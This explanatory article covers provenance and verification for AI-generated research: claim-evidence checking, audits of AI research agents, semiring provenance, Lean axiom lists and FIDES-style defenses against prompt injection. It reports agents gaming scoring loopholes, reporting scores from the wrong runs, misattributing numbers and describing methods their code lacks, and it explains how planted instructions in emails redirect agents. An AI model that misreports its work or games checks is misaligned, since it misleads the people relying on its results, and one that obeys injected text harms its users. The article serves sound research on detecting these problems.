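*ScientistOne* presents a Google system that works this way. The system reads the literature, develops a solution in code and writes a paper about it. Its developers call their requirement *Chain-of-Evidence* and divide claims into four types, each with its own kind of evidence.

| Type | Example from the paper behind C3 | Evidence required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Citation | "Agent A showed that the probe detects deception" | The cited work exists, and its content fits the description |
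| Numerical | "The probe's score fell from 0.62 to 0.31" | A recorded output, such as a log line, contains the value |
| Methodological | "We trained M1 on short factual questions" | The code does this |
| Conclusion | "The method reduces deception" | The claim follows from other supported claims by reasoning that a reader can verify |

The system first uses a language model to draft an outline and tag every factual claim in it with a particular log line, score, reference or ablation (a test with one component removed). Ordinary code then checks that each piece of evidence exists and that the headline score is the one the best run achieved. Results from competing methods must come from the system's own summary of the literature or be marked "estimated".

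Fixed rules can't catch everything, so a language model next looks for contradictions, exaggerations and missing comparisons. Another call to the model rewrites the outline, dropping or softening whatever lacks support. The system repeats this cycle at most twice, and if too few claims have support by then, it stops without writing a paper.

Otherwise, it writes the paper section by section from the checked outline. New wording can introduce new errors, so a *claim verifier* goes through the draft again:

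- For a numerical claim, it looks for the number within three lines of the cited log line.
- For a citation, a language model judges whether the abstract of the cited work supports the sentence.
- For a methodological claim, it measures how much wording the sentence shares with the cited part of the log.

The verifier has no rule for conclusions, and the developers list checking them as an open problem. This is a serious gap for the running example, because C3 and C4 are both conclusions. The verifier could confirm that the score fell and that an abstract asserts C1, but only the language model's general review of the outline would cover the step from those two facts to C3.

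In 15 papers, 627 of 639 numerical claims matched the log lines in their tags, to within 5%. Most of the 12 failures were the checker's mistakes, such as treating the "80GB" in the description of a graphics card as a result. But the check compares only the numbers, so it would pass a claim that presented the baseline's score as the new method's if the tag pointed to the line with the baseline's score. The tag is the writing model's own account of the claim's source, and experiments discussed under withdrawal examine whether such accounts are true.

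In its last step, the system strips every tag from the paper. This makes the text cleaner for human readers, but anyone who builds on the paper loses the links between its sentences and their evidence. If C1 appeared in such a paper, the team behind C3 would have to accept it without checking or search for the experiment themselves. The system already creates and checks the tags, so publishing them alongside the paper would take little extra work.

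### An audit of 75 papers

*ScientistOne* also compares its system with four others. Each system wrote three papers on each of five computer-engineering problems, such as sending data between clouds cheaply, and all five systems ran on the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The audit reran the submitted code, compared its score with the one reported in the paper, and looked up every reference in scholarly databases. Language models judged, by majority vote, whether the code broke the task's rules and whether the method section described what the code did.

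| System | Score confirmed | Rules broken | References invented | Method matches code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Scientist-v2 (Sakana AI) | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| *ScientistOne* | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

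The score check covers only 12 papers per system because one task's score depends on hardware speed. Among the four older systems, up to 21% of references matched no real publication, as few as 42% of papers passed the score check, and the method matched the code in 20% to 80% of papers.

Since the language model was the same throughout, much of the difference probably comes from how each system handles evidence. DeepScientist and AI-Researcher wrote references from the model's memory and invented the most. The two systems that invented none retrieved their references from databases before writing. AutoResearchClaw generates its code and its paper in separate phases, and the agent that writes the paper never sees how the code works. One of its papers describes a scheduling method called STAR, with a compact encoding for conflicts and a quick approximation of the cost. The code contains neither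 the encoding nor the approximation, although the reported score was within 3% of the rerun's score.

The comparison favors ScientistOne, since its developers designed the audit and adapted the other systems to tasks those systems weren't built for. They say this mismatch explains most of the rule-breaking by Sakana's system and part of its poor result on matching the code. One of ScientistOne's own solutions exploited a loophole in a task's scoring, but only one of five automated judgements flagged it, so it didn't count as a violation. Another of its papers described its method as "LLM-guided evolutionary search" when the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called a language model. The reference check establishes only that a cited work exists, so a real paper cited for something it never showed would pass.

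### Real numbers in the wrong place

Sakana's system failed the score check seven times, and in four of those cases it had submitted the code from one run and reported the score from another. One paper reported a score of 25.39, which was a real result but came from an ablation, while the submitted code scored 22.79.

*Beyond fabrication*, from October 2026, measured how common this is using a benchmark in which nine AI agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent scientific papers. An AI judge carried out the benchmark's integrity check, and only 21 of the 135 submissions passed. The judge often found that the paper didn't match the work, for example by claiming 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320. Cheating, such as hard-coding results, was rare by comparison.

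The researchers then labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors. Among the other 211, 158 were traceable to the right result, 47 existed in the agent's files but described something else, and six had no source in the files. Misattribution accounted for 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers (about 81% after correcting for how the study chose its sample). One paper reported a standard deviation as an error rate, another reported the baseline's result as the proposed method's, and a third reported an overhead factor of 1.57, a value found only in a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds. The six numbers without a source may not be inventions, since an agent can compute a value without saving it.

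The study's stricter checker, which looks for a number's source as well as its value, is also a test of how much of an evidence record software can rebuild afterwards. For each number in a paper, it collects the entries in the result files that round to the same value. It then compares the set of words around the number, *C*, with the set of words in the entry's field names and file path, *E*:

score = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

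Here |C ∩ E| is the number of words the two sets share, and |C ∪ E| is the number of distinct words across both. A sentence about half-chain entropy scores well against a field named `half_chain_entropy_bits`. The checker also repeats the search with up to ten false values close to the real one. It certifies the number only if the best score is at least 0.12 and the real value scores higher than every false one.

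The numbers that the certification method accepts are nearly always traceable, but it misses most of the traceable ones. A language model given the same evidence accepted 95% of the traceable numbers, but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. The two methods work better together. On claims not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted were traceable.

In the 99 submissions the checker could process, it certified on average 76% and 63% of the numbers from two OpenAI agents, and between 8% and 17% for each of the other seven agents. The checker recovered a similar share of each agent's traceable numbers, so the gap probably reflects how the agents report their results. The study suggests that agents should insert values directly from clearly named result files instead of retyping them. This would prevent most of the misattributions and also record the source of each number.

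### Checking claims against code

A number can come from the right run and still mislead if the code does something other than what the paper describes. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents ReAgent, a system that checks both the number's origin and whether the code matches the paper. It turns each claim into a structured record of the method, data, settings, metric and reported result, then finds the corresponding code. Before running the experiment, it searches the code for problems such as missing methods, hard-coded results and test data that leaks into training. During the run, it may make small repairs, such as correcting a file path, but may not change the method. It stores the commands, settings and outputs as evidence for the claim.

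For their test, Shen and colleagues started with 188 repositories from AutoSOTA, an automated research system that publishes its reports and code. They excluded 92, mostly because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. They manually audited the remaining 96 and found that 28 had code inconsistent with the report. The most common problem was a method that differed substantially from its description, followed by data leakage.

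Only 33 repositories reproduced their reported results, and in eight of those the code didn't match the method described in the report. ReAgent caught seven of these mismatches by inspecting the code. A rerun alone would have missed them because the results matched. One report, for example, credited a particular statistical technique with reducing error from 0.1829 to 0.1539, but the evaluation code used a different technique.

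ReAgent matched the human auditors' verdicts on both the code and the rerun for 71% of repositories, compared with 35% for Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent. It can help decide what a person should check first, but because it got at least one verdict wrong for the other 29%, a label should still record its verdict as an AI system's check.

ReAgent's verdicts distinguish a failed check from one that nobody could complete. One repository reported an image-quality score of 32.24, but the rerun reached only 30.66 because a file that should have contained a trained model contained a web page. ReAgent marked the claim *blocked* instead of *mismatched*, since the full experiment had never run.

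### Measuring the record behind C3

Rasheed and colleagues propose the Auditable Autonomous Research standard, a set of four measures of how well a reader can check a research agent's output. They treat the record as a graph that runs from sources through reasoning steps to claims. Each link has a type, such as *supports* or *contradicts*.

- *Provenance coverage* is the number of claims with a complete path back to their sources, divided by the number of all claims.
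- *Provenance soundness* is the share of citations in which the source entails the claim. A checker rates each pair from 0 to 1, and the pair counts if its rating exceeds a threshold chosen for the field.
- *Contradiction transparency* is the number of conflicts between sources that the agent reported, divided by the number that exist.
- *Audit effort* is the average time, in minutes, that an expert needs to verify a claim from the graph and the sources.

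Suppose the paper behind C3 makes four claims:

| Claim | Cited evidence |
| --- | --- |
| The probe's score fell from 0.62 to 0.31 | Run log |
| The training data contained no test questions | Data list |
| M1 remained as capable as before | None |
| C3: the method reduces deception | Run log; paper with C1 |

Three of the four claims have a path to their evidence, so coverage is 0.75. The fourth has none, so nobody can check whether the training damaged M1.

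Soundness is harder to apply. The paper has four citations, and the first two sources clearly entail their claims. The other two are cited for C3, and neither entails it alone. The log shows a falling score but doesn't show that the score measures deception, and the paper with C1 contains nothing about the training method. Read literally, the formula gives 2 out of 4, although the two sources together reasonably support C3. Handling such claims would require scoring each support set as a whole instead of each citation separately.

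Contradiction transparency for C1 is zero divided by zero, because there are no known conflicts to report. No source contradicts the claim, since nobody has tested the probe on answers of equal length, which is the test most likely to produce a conflict. A label should show "no conflicts known" and add that nobody has run this test.

Audit effort for C3 might be ten minutes, enough to follow the links from C3 to the run log, to C1 and on to data set D1. Rasheed and colleagues want verification to take far less effort than the research, and by that standard ten minutes is excellent. They also suggest counting the steps and sources in a claim's path, which is easier than timing people, and C3's path is short. But reading the answers in D1 and noticing that the deceptive ones are all longer takes much more time than following the path to D1.

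Suppose the team fills in the missing evidence and every other check succeeds: the references exist, the numbers match the right log lines, the code does what the paper describes, and a rerun gives the same scores. The probe still responds to length, and C3 is still unsupported. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a repository can be consistent with its report and still contain an inappropriate experiment. *Beyond fabrication* likewise certifies where a number came from, not whether the experiment was sound. A complete record lets a reader trace C3 back to D1, but somebody has to open D1 and read the answers to find out whether it tests deception at all.

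## Computing the status a claim inherits

If somebody opens D1 and grades C1, software can use two rules to compute the status of every claim that rests on C1. A claim that needs all its premises gets the lowest status among them. A claim with alternative support sets gets the status of the best set.

The step from the premises to the claim needs a grade as well, because true premises can lead to a false conclusion. The full rule is therefore:

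status of a claim = the highest value, over its support sets, of min(grade of the step, status of each premise in the set)

This example uses four grades: 0 if nobody has checked the claim, 1 if somebody has read the write-up, 2 if somebody has rerun the work, and 3 if another team has replicated it with new data. C1 gets a 1 because R. Osei read the write-up and nobody did more. The grades for C2 to C6 are invented, and in the table we assume that either C4 or C6 would be enough to support C5 without a further step.

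| Claim | Grade of its own step | Status of its premises | Inherited status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C1 | 1 | C1a: 2 | 1 |
| C2 | 2 | C1: 1 | 1 |
| C3 | 3 | C1: 1 | 1 |
| C4 | 2 | C2: 1 and C3: 1 | 1 |
| C6 | 2 | None | 2 |
| C5 | None needed | C4: 1 or C6: 2 | 2 |

Although its team did everything right, C3 gets only a 1 because another team's replication of the training result doesn't establish that the probe detects deception. C5 gets a 2 because the audit doesn't depend on C1.

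These grades have the same flaw as ladders, because they put different checks on one scale. Running the calculation separately for each check fixes this when a claim needs all its premises, but can fail when the claim has alternative sets of support. Suppose somebody has reviewed all the code behind C4 but nobody has replicated the results, while the audit has been replicated but its code has not been reviewed. The separate calculations would show C5 passing both checks, although neither argument for it has passed both. A label should therefore list the passed checks for each support set, so that anyone relying on C5 can judge whether any single set is good enough.

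### Provenance semirings

The two rules are a special case of a theory from database research. A database query builds new rows out of stored ones, and users often want to know which stored rows a result depends on. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, noticed that researchers' separate methods for incomplete data, uncertain data, duplicate rows and lists of contributing rows all had the same form. Every stored row carries a tag. The query multiplies tags when a result needs two rows together ("and") and adds them when it can reach the same result in two ways ("or").

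What adding and multiplying mean depends on the tags. They only have to form a *commutative semiring*, a set of values with these properties:

- order and grouping make no difference to a sum or a product;
- adding 0 changes nothing, and multiplying by 0 gives 0;
- multiplying by 1 changes nothing;
- a·(b + c) = a·b + a·c, the distributive law.

Green and colleagues proved that the usual rules for rearranging a query hold exactly when the tags form a commutative semiring. For research claims, 0 means "no support" and 1 means "needs no further support". Ordered grades form a commutative semiring when addition takes the higher of two grades and multiplication takes the lower. Sets of doubts like those in Denning's model also form one, because any distributive lattice is a commutative semiring, as *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (2011) notes.

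The most informative tag is the calculation itself, written out but not yet evaluated. Write c for C1 and s2, s3, s4 and s6 for the steps that lead to C2, C3, C4 and C6. Then:

```
C2 = c·s2
C3 = c·s3
C4 = C2·C3·s4  =  c²·s2·s3·s4
C5 = C4 + C6   =  c²·s2·s3·s4 + s6
```

The exponent in c² records that the argument for C4 uses C1 twice, and the plus sign separates the two support sets of C5. Anyone who has this expression can put in whichever kind of value they care about:

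| Values | "Or" | "And" | Result for C5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intact or failed, with C1 failed | Either | Both | Intact, thanks to the audit |
| Grades | The higher | The lower | 2 |
| Number of derivations | Sum | Product | 2 |
| Every source involved | Union | Union | c, s2, s3, s4, s6 |

The last row is ordinary taint tracking, which loses the "or". Green and colleagues give a small database example of the same problem. A query on three stored rows, p, r and s, produces two results that both have the source list {r, s}. Their full expressions are 2r² + rs and 2s² + rs. The first result therefore follows from r alone and the second from s alone, so only the first survives if s turns out to be unreliable. This distinction mattered for their own project, a system for sharing data between organisations. According to their 2007 slides, they wanted to use provenance to decide which data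 to trust and to carry deletions through to later results.

Research labels don't usually need the coefficients and exponents. *Query By Provenance* (2016) describes a simpler record that keeps only the set of sources for each derivation. The record for C5 would contain {c, s2, s3, s4} and {s6}, which are C5's support sets traced back to the start.

The theory also covers circular support. If a survey accepts C1 because a later paper relied on it, and that paper cites the survey as its evidence for C1, each can serve as the other's justification indefinitely. Green and colleagues define a result's tag as a sum over all its derivation trees, and the leaves of each tree must be stored data. Circular support with no underlying experiment has no such tree, so its sum is 0. Software that computes grades gets the same answer if it starts every claim at the lowest grade and raises it only when its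 support justifies the change.

Evidence against a claim is harder to include because the basic theory has no subtraction. New evidence can raise a claim's status but cannot lower it. If a replication of C1 fails, somebody has to lower C1's own grade by hand before the rules can account for the failure in the claims that depend on C1.

### Why a finished score is not enough

With grades, it makes no difference that C4 uses C1 twice, because the lower of 1 and 1 is still 1. With probabilities it does. Let C1 hold with probability 0.9, and let the further steps to C2, C3 and C4 hold with probabilities 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, each independent of the others. Suppose the two teams publish only their finished scores, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for C2 and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for C3. Whoever writes C4 would naturally multiply them:

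0.72 × 0.81 × 0.95 = 0.554

This counts the risk that C1 is false twice. C1 is either true for both teams or false for both, so it should enter once:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.616

(This is the probability that the argument for C4 holds. M2 might rarely deceive even if the argument is wrong.)

The error in this case makes C4 look weaker than it is, which is fairly harmless. With alternative support, the same mistake makes a conclusion look stronger. Suppose the auditors behind C6 also used the probe, and that their own step holds with probability 0.7. C6 then has a score of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Combining the finished scores of C4 and C6 as if they were independent gives

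1 − (1 − 0.616) × (1 − 0.63) = 0.858

But if C1 is false, both arguments fail together. Counting it once gives

0.9 × [1 − (1 − 0.684) × (1 − 0.7)] = 0.815

where 0.684 is the product of the three steps that lead from C1 to C4. The chance that C5 has no valid support is thus 18.5%, not 14.2%. The difference becomes much larger once somebody discovers the flaw in D1. A reader who believed the audit was independent would drop C4 and still put C5 at 0.63, the audit's finished score, when in fact nothing supports it any more.

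The distributive law, which semirings require, fails here. The formula for independent alternatives, 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), gives one answer if C1 is multiplied in at the end and another if it is multiplied into each alternative first. Probabilities therefore can't be passed from claim to claim as numbers alone. The usual solution, which *Semiring Provenance for Lightweight Description Logics* (2023) also mentions, is to pass along the and-or expression and compute the probability from that. *ProvSQL* (2025) describes a working database system that tracks both provenance and probability. In one of its examples, a query returns Paris if any two of three people's records are present. If each record were correct with probability 0.9, treating the three pairs as independent would give 0.993, but the right answer is 0.972.

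So the graph has to accompany the claim. If the label for C5 contains only "0.858", readers can't correct it because they can't tell that C1 was used twice. Green and colleagues proved that evaluating the full expression at the end gives the same result as computing with any particular kind of tag from the start. A laboratory can therefore store the expression once and let each reader apply their own grades, including a reader who trusts the team behind C1 less than the laboratory does.

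If a conclusion needs ten premises and each has two alternative support sets, the conclusion's full list of support sets has 1,024 entries. Storing the graph without expanding it avoids writing out this list, but exact probabilities can still take very long to compute when many arguments share premises. There is also no good way to establish that C1 holds with probability 0.9 rather than 0.8. Nor can the calculation correct for a shared error that nobody has recorded, such as two teams unknowingly using the same flawed data. For most research labels, grades with a list of support sets are probably the better choice, and probabilities are more useful for finding out which premises matter.

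### Over-tainting

Under the lowest-status rule, a claim is marked if any premise below it is unchecked. Suppose people have checked 95% of all basic claims, far more than any field manages today, and the unchecked ones are scattered at random. A conclusion that rests on 10 basic claims then has a 60% chance of being unmarked. With 50 claims the chance is 8%, and with 100 it is 0.6%. A typical machine-learning result easily rests on 100 once the graph includes datasets, software libraries and benchmarks. Nearly every conclusion therefore ends up with the same mark, and people soon stop reading a warning they see on everything.

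One remedy is to exclude from the calculation anything the claim doesn't depend on. The paper behind C3 cites a survey that the paper's writer only glanced at, so C3 shouldn't inherit the survey's problems. But somebody has to judge which citations matter, and the graph will miss sources that shaped the work without supporting it.

Recording alternative support sets also removes many marks, as it does for C5. The danger is that authors have a reason to add alternatives. The rule takes the best support set, so a single overrated set is enough to raise the conclusion's grade, and each added alternative makes an overrated set more likely. An alternative should count only after somebody has confirmed that it would suffice by itself.

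A third possibility is to name the specific doubt instead of using the general mark, since "rests on unchecked work" applies to nearly everything. A label like "rests on C1, which nobody has tested with answers of equal length" applies to few claims and shows a reader what to test. The lists of doubts get long, though, and readers have to decide which ones matter for their purpose.

The most direct remedy is to check the premises that many claims share. In the version where the auditors used the probe, confirming C1 beyond doubt would raise C5 from 0.815 to 0.905. Confirming the step to C2 would raise it only to 0.861, and confirming the auditors' own step would raise it to 0.900. C1 is the best thing to check because both arguments depend on it, even though it is already more certain than either of those steps.

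### Plato's Cave

Another way to avoid over-tainting is to let a weak premise lower a claim's score without determining it. *Plato's Cave* (Kunzler Maldaner, Valle and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for the argument inside a single paper. A language model splits the paper into at most 16 statements, gives each a role such as *hypothesis*, *evidence* or *conclusion*, and draws arrows between them. AI agents then search the web and rate each statement on six scales, including credibility and reproducibility. The system combines these ratings into a quality score between 0 and 1.

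Trust then passes along the arrows. With the default settings, a statement's trust is

trust = own quality × the lowest value, over its parents, of (parent's trust × strength of the arrow)

This is stricter than taking the lowest status, because the values also shrink with each step. If every quality is 0.9 and every arrow has strength 0.8, trust falls from 0.9 to 0.34 in three steps. To keep long arguments from collapsing, the system doesn't apply this trust in full when it scores the paper. It multiplies the strength of each arrow by

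0.917 + 0.083 × parent's trust

A parent with no trust thus reduces an arrow's strength by about 8%. The parent's own quality also makes up a fifth of the strength, so a worthless premise weakens the arrow by somewhat more than 8%. Doubts about claims further back affect the arrow only through the parent's trust, so they can weaken it by at most about 8%. In the running example, a flaw in C1 would hardly weaken the arrow from C3 to C4. Kunzler Maldaner and colleagues set the floor high on purpose because the system shows scores while many ratings are still missing. Users can lower the floor.

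A more serious problem is that the arrows run from the hypothesis towards the conclusion. In the example the system gives its language model, a measured accuracy of 95% is a child of the hypothesis it supports, so trust in the measurement depends on trust in the hypothesis. If the measurement were wrong, the hypothesis would keep its trust score, which is the opposite of what inheritance should do. The default rule also treats all parents as necessary, so a second, independent source can't raise a statement's trust, although the overall score does give separate credit for several routes from hypothesis to conclusion.

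The pilot covered 104 papers in economics, computing and psychology that had already been labeled *good*, *neutral* or *bad*. Given a random good paper and a random bad one, the system scores the good one higher about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its scores had a moderate rank correlation of 0.395 with the three labels. Processing a paper took a median of 65 minutes and cost about $0.15. The results probably overstate the system's accuracy, because Kunzler Maldaner and colleagues tuned the settings on the same 104 papers. They didn't compare the system with any outside method, such as asking a language model to grade the papers directly. They also report no scores with trust propagation switched off, so the pilot provides no evidence that passing trust along the arrows helps.

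### Exact inheritance in Lean

Mathematics has a system in which inheritance works exactly. Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program at its core, the kernel, checks every step. Authors who haven't finished a proof can write `sorry` in its place, and Lean accepts the theorem with a warning. Later theorems can then use it like any other:

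```
theorem first_result  : 2 + 2 = 5 := sorry
theorem second_result : 5 = 2 + 2 := first_result.symm

#print axioms second_result
-- 'second_result' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

The second theorem's proof is correct, assuming the first theorem. The editor puts blue check marks next to it because they cover only the theorem's own proof. But `sorry` is technically an axiom, `sorryAx`, that proves anything. The last command lists every axiom a theorem uses, directly or through other theorems, so `sorryAx` would still appear even if there were a thousand theorems between the `sorry` and the final result. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, advises readers to accept only three standard axioms in this list.

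This works because a Lean proof can use an earlier result only by naming it. A team can rely on C1 without citing it, but the kernel would reject a proof that omitted such a dependency. The dependency graph is therefore complete without anyone filling it in. The kernel also checks the inference from premises to conclusion, which in empirical research needs a separate judgement. Alternative support needs no special rule, because someone who finds a second proof of a theorem, one without `sorry`, can give it its own name, and it gets its own list of axioms.

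An author can also make a missing premise a hypothesis of the theorem. In May 2026, ChatGPT disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry, with an argument that relies on a deep theorem of number theory. Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026) recounts how an AI system then produced a Lean proof that the deep theorem implies the counterexample. The axiom list of such a proof can be clean because the unproved part is now a hypothesis in the theorem's statement, so readers have to check both the list and the statement.

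Lean's developers have also dealt with over-tainting. Some proofs rely on the result of a long calculation run as compiled code, which is fast but requires trusting the compiler. Every such proof used to depend on the same axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`, whichever calculation it used. Since version 4.29, each calculation has its own axiom, so a reader can see which calculations to check by other means.

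A mock proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from September 2026 shows why these marks are useful. The security firm Trail of Bits found that Lean's definition of a text-slicing function and the function's compiled code could give different answers. For one extremely large position in a text, the definition returned nothing and the compiled code returned the whole text. This mismatch yields a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. In Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the result has its blue check marks, but the axiom list contains a fourth entry for the compiled calculation. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

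The list can be wrong if the software that produces it has bugs. Rute (2025), in a discussion among Lean users, warned that the command for printing axioms is part of the user interface and may have bugs. The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI help, that contained no `sorry`. According to the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, it exploited an error in the kernel, which Lean's developers fixed an hour after receiving a report. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) adds that the exploit also worked against *comparator*, the strictest check that Lean's developers recommend. Comparator now comes with several independently written kernels, so a false proof would have to pass all of them.

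### When the formal statement isn't the intended one

Kernel bugs are rare and fixable. A more common problem is that the statement proved in Lean isn't the one the author meant, and no axiom list will reveal this. For example, 3/2 equals 1 for natural numbers in Lean because division rounds down, so someone who writes n^(3/2) may get a correct proof about n instead.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance but is false. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody can prove a false statement, so the dangerous mistakes are those that leave the statement true but weaker than intended.

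A Lean expert can spot such an error in a two-line statement, but it is much harder when the statement relies on long definitions. Stating the Hodge conjecture in one Lean version takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Lean's standard mathematics library. The company Axiom has published a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked the ones for the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. He considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the definitions are right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. A claim inherits its status from its definitions as well as its other premises, but the axiom list leaves the definitions out.

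This problem already arises in AI-generated mathematics. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers written by an internal model and withdrew three within a day. None of the three had Lean code. Of the 290 theorems that did, Xena counts about 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but labeling the whole paper "checked in Lean" would wrongly imply that the main theorem had been checked, when only the corollary had.

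Comparator can prevent part of this. Someone the reader trusts first writes a file with the intended statement and no proof. The software accepts a proof only if the statement it proves, including every definition used, exactly matches the one in that file, so an AI system can't swap in an easier theorem. A person still has to make sure the trusted file states the intended theorem correctly.

A statement can be correct without the written proof that comes with it being valid. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a short proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The result is true, but the proof factorised the polynomial wrongly. The model found the right factors and returned a valid Lean proof. A user who saw only that the code compiled might have concluded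 that the original proof was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. The estimate in Lemma 8.6 needs m + 4 derivatives in the paper but m + 5 in the closest Lean theorem, which uses a different calculation and proves a weaker result. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem, but they argue that it doesn't verify the arguments in the paper. They don't claim that the paper's lemma is wrong.

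A mathematician who cites the blow-up theorem therefore inherits Lean's check. That check does not cover Lemma 8.6, so anyone who uses the lemma has to verify the written argument or use the version that needs one more derivative.

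## Carrying labels through a language model

Software can compute a status for C4 because somebody has listed what C4 depends on. When an AI agent reads ten papers and writes a review, there is usually no such list. In an ordinary program, the code shows the dependencies. In the earlier database example, `query` depends on `name` because one line joins the two. A language model has no such lines to inspect, and any part of its prompt may affect any word of the output. A paper can even affect a review that never mentions it, by leading the model to leave out a rival method.

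Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sightline* that existing tools mostly take one of two extremes. Some assume that labels stop at the model, and so miss every real influence. Others give the output the labels of all its inputs, which misses nothing but also marks output that never used the doubtful input. Only the second approach is safe. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls carrying labels through language models an open problem and concludes that, for now, the output has to carry all the input labels.

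### FIDES and CaMeL

FIDES, a Microsoft system, builds a working agent on that cautious rule. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, designed it to stop prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or email and an agent that reads the text obeys them. Every piece of data is either trusted or untrusted, and a second label lists who may read it. The agent's *planner* decides which tool to call next. With taint tracking, the simplest planner works like this:

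1. The user's request enters the conversation, labelled trusted.
2. The model reads the conversation and replies. The reply gets the combined label of everything in the conversation, so [reply] = [m₁] ⊕ [m₂] ⊕ … ⊕ [mₙ] for messages m₁ to mₙ.
3. If the reply requests a tool call, the system compares the call's label with a policy, such as "only a trusted conversation may send money", and refuses the call if it fails.
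4. Otherwise the tool runs. Its result gets the combined label of the call, its arguments and whatever data the tool read.
5. The result joins the conversation, and the planner returns to step 2.

A single untrusted result in step 5 makes the rest of the conversation untrusted. This is Biba's low-water-mark policy, and it leads to the same over-tainting.

FIDES avoids much of this by hiding data from the planner. When a tool returns data with a worse label than the conversation's, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name, such as `#paper_3.text`. The planner can pass that name to another tool, which receives the real contents and their label. If the task requires reading the text, the planner passes it to a *quarantined* model, which has no tools, and FIDES stores the answer in a new variable. The planner can also ask for a yes-or-no answer and read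 it directly, which a policy may allow because one bit is too small to contain a hidden instruction.

CaMeL, another system of this kind, makes its plan from the user's trusted request. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), an interpreter then tracks which values depend on which and checks the policies at each tool call. *SPA* (2026) also gives each result the label of the context in which its step ran, which is the usual way to catch implicit flows like the one from `name` to `discount`.

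These systems need initial labels, but most papers come without any. *APPA* (2026) lists a source with no label as unresolved. It grants a permission only if the permission would still hold once somebody supplied the label, so an unlabelled paper never counts as checked by default.

### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with OpenAI's GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office tasks in four simulated settings. Without label checks, 152 planted instructions succeeded against an ordinary agent. None succeeded with the checks on, whether or not the agent used variables. AgentDojo's scoring counted a few successes, but Costa and colleagues found on inspection that these were blocked calls, permitted actions or changes to text that didn't affect the agent's plan. The checks also stopped a lot of legitimate work. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there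 was no attack.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Variables recover part of the loss in every setting except travel. Many of the travel tools could already run in an untrusted conversation, so variables brought no benefit there, and GPT-4o sometimes mishandled them. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. With the checks off, 21 injections succeeded against FIDES, because nothing then stops the planner from opening a variable and reading the untrusted text inside. A stricter version, whose planner can never open a variable, blocked every injection even without checks, but it completed fewer tasks than FIDES without checks in all four settings.

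AgentDojo mostly measures whether an attacker can make an agent take some action, but in a literature review the harm is in the text the agent produces. Costa and colleagues describe an email that tells the quarantined model to return an empty summary. FIDES would pass that summary on, correctly labelled as untrusted. Likewise, keeping C1 in a variable protects the agent's later work but can't improve the review, because whichever model writes the review has to read C1.

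### Permissive propagation

If the combined label marks too much, the alternative is *permissive* propagation, which identifies the inputs that mattered and passes on only their labels. In one version, which Costa and colleagues describe but don't use, software estimates which messages influenced an answer, and the model then rewrites the answer from those messages alone. The discarded text can affect the new answer only through the choice of what to discard. Other versions keep the original answer and drop the labels that seem irrelevant, so they no longer guarantee that the answer's label reflects every input that influenced it.

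Removing a paper and checking whether the output changes doesn't reveal the paper's influence if another paper contains the same content. If a survey repeats C1, removing either the survey or the original alone leaves the output unchanged, so neither appears to have influenced it.

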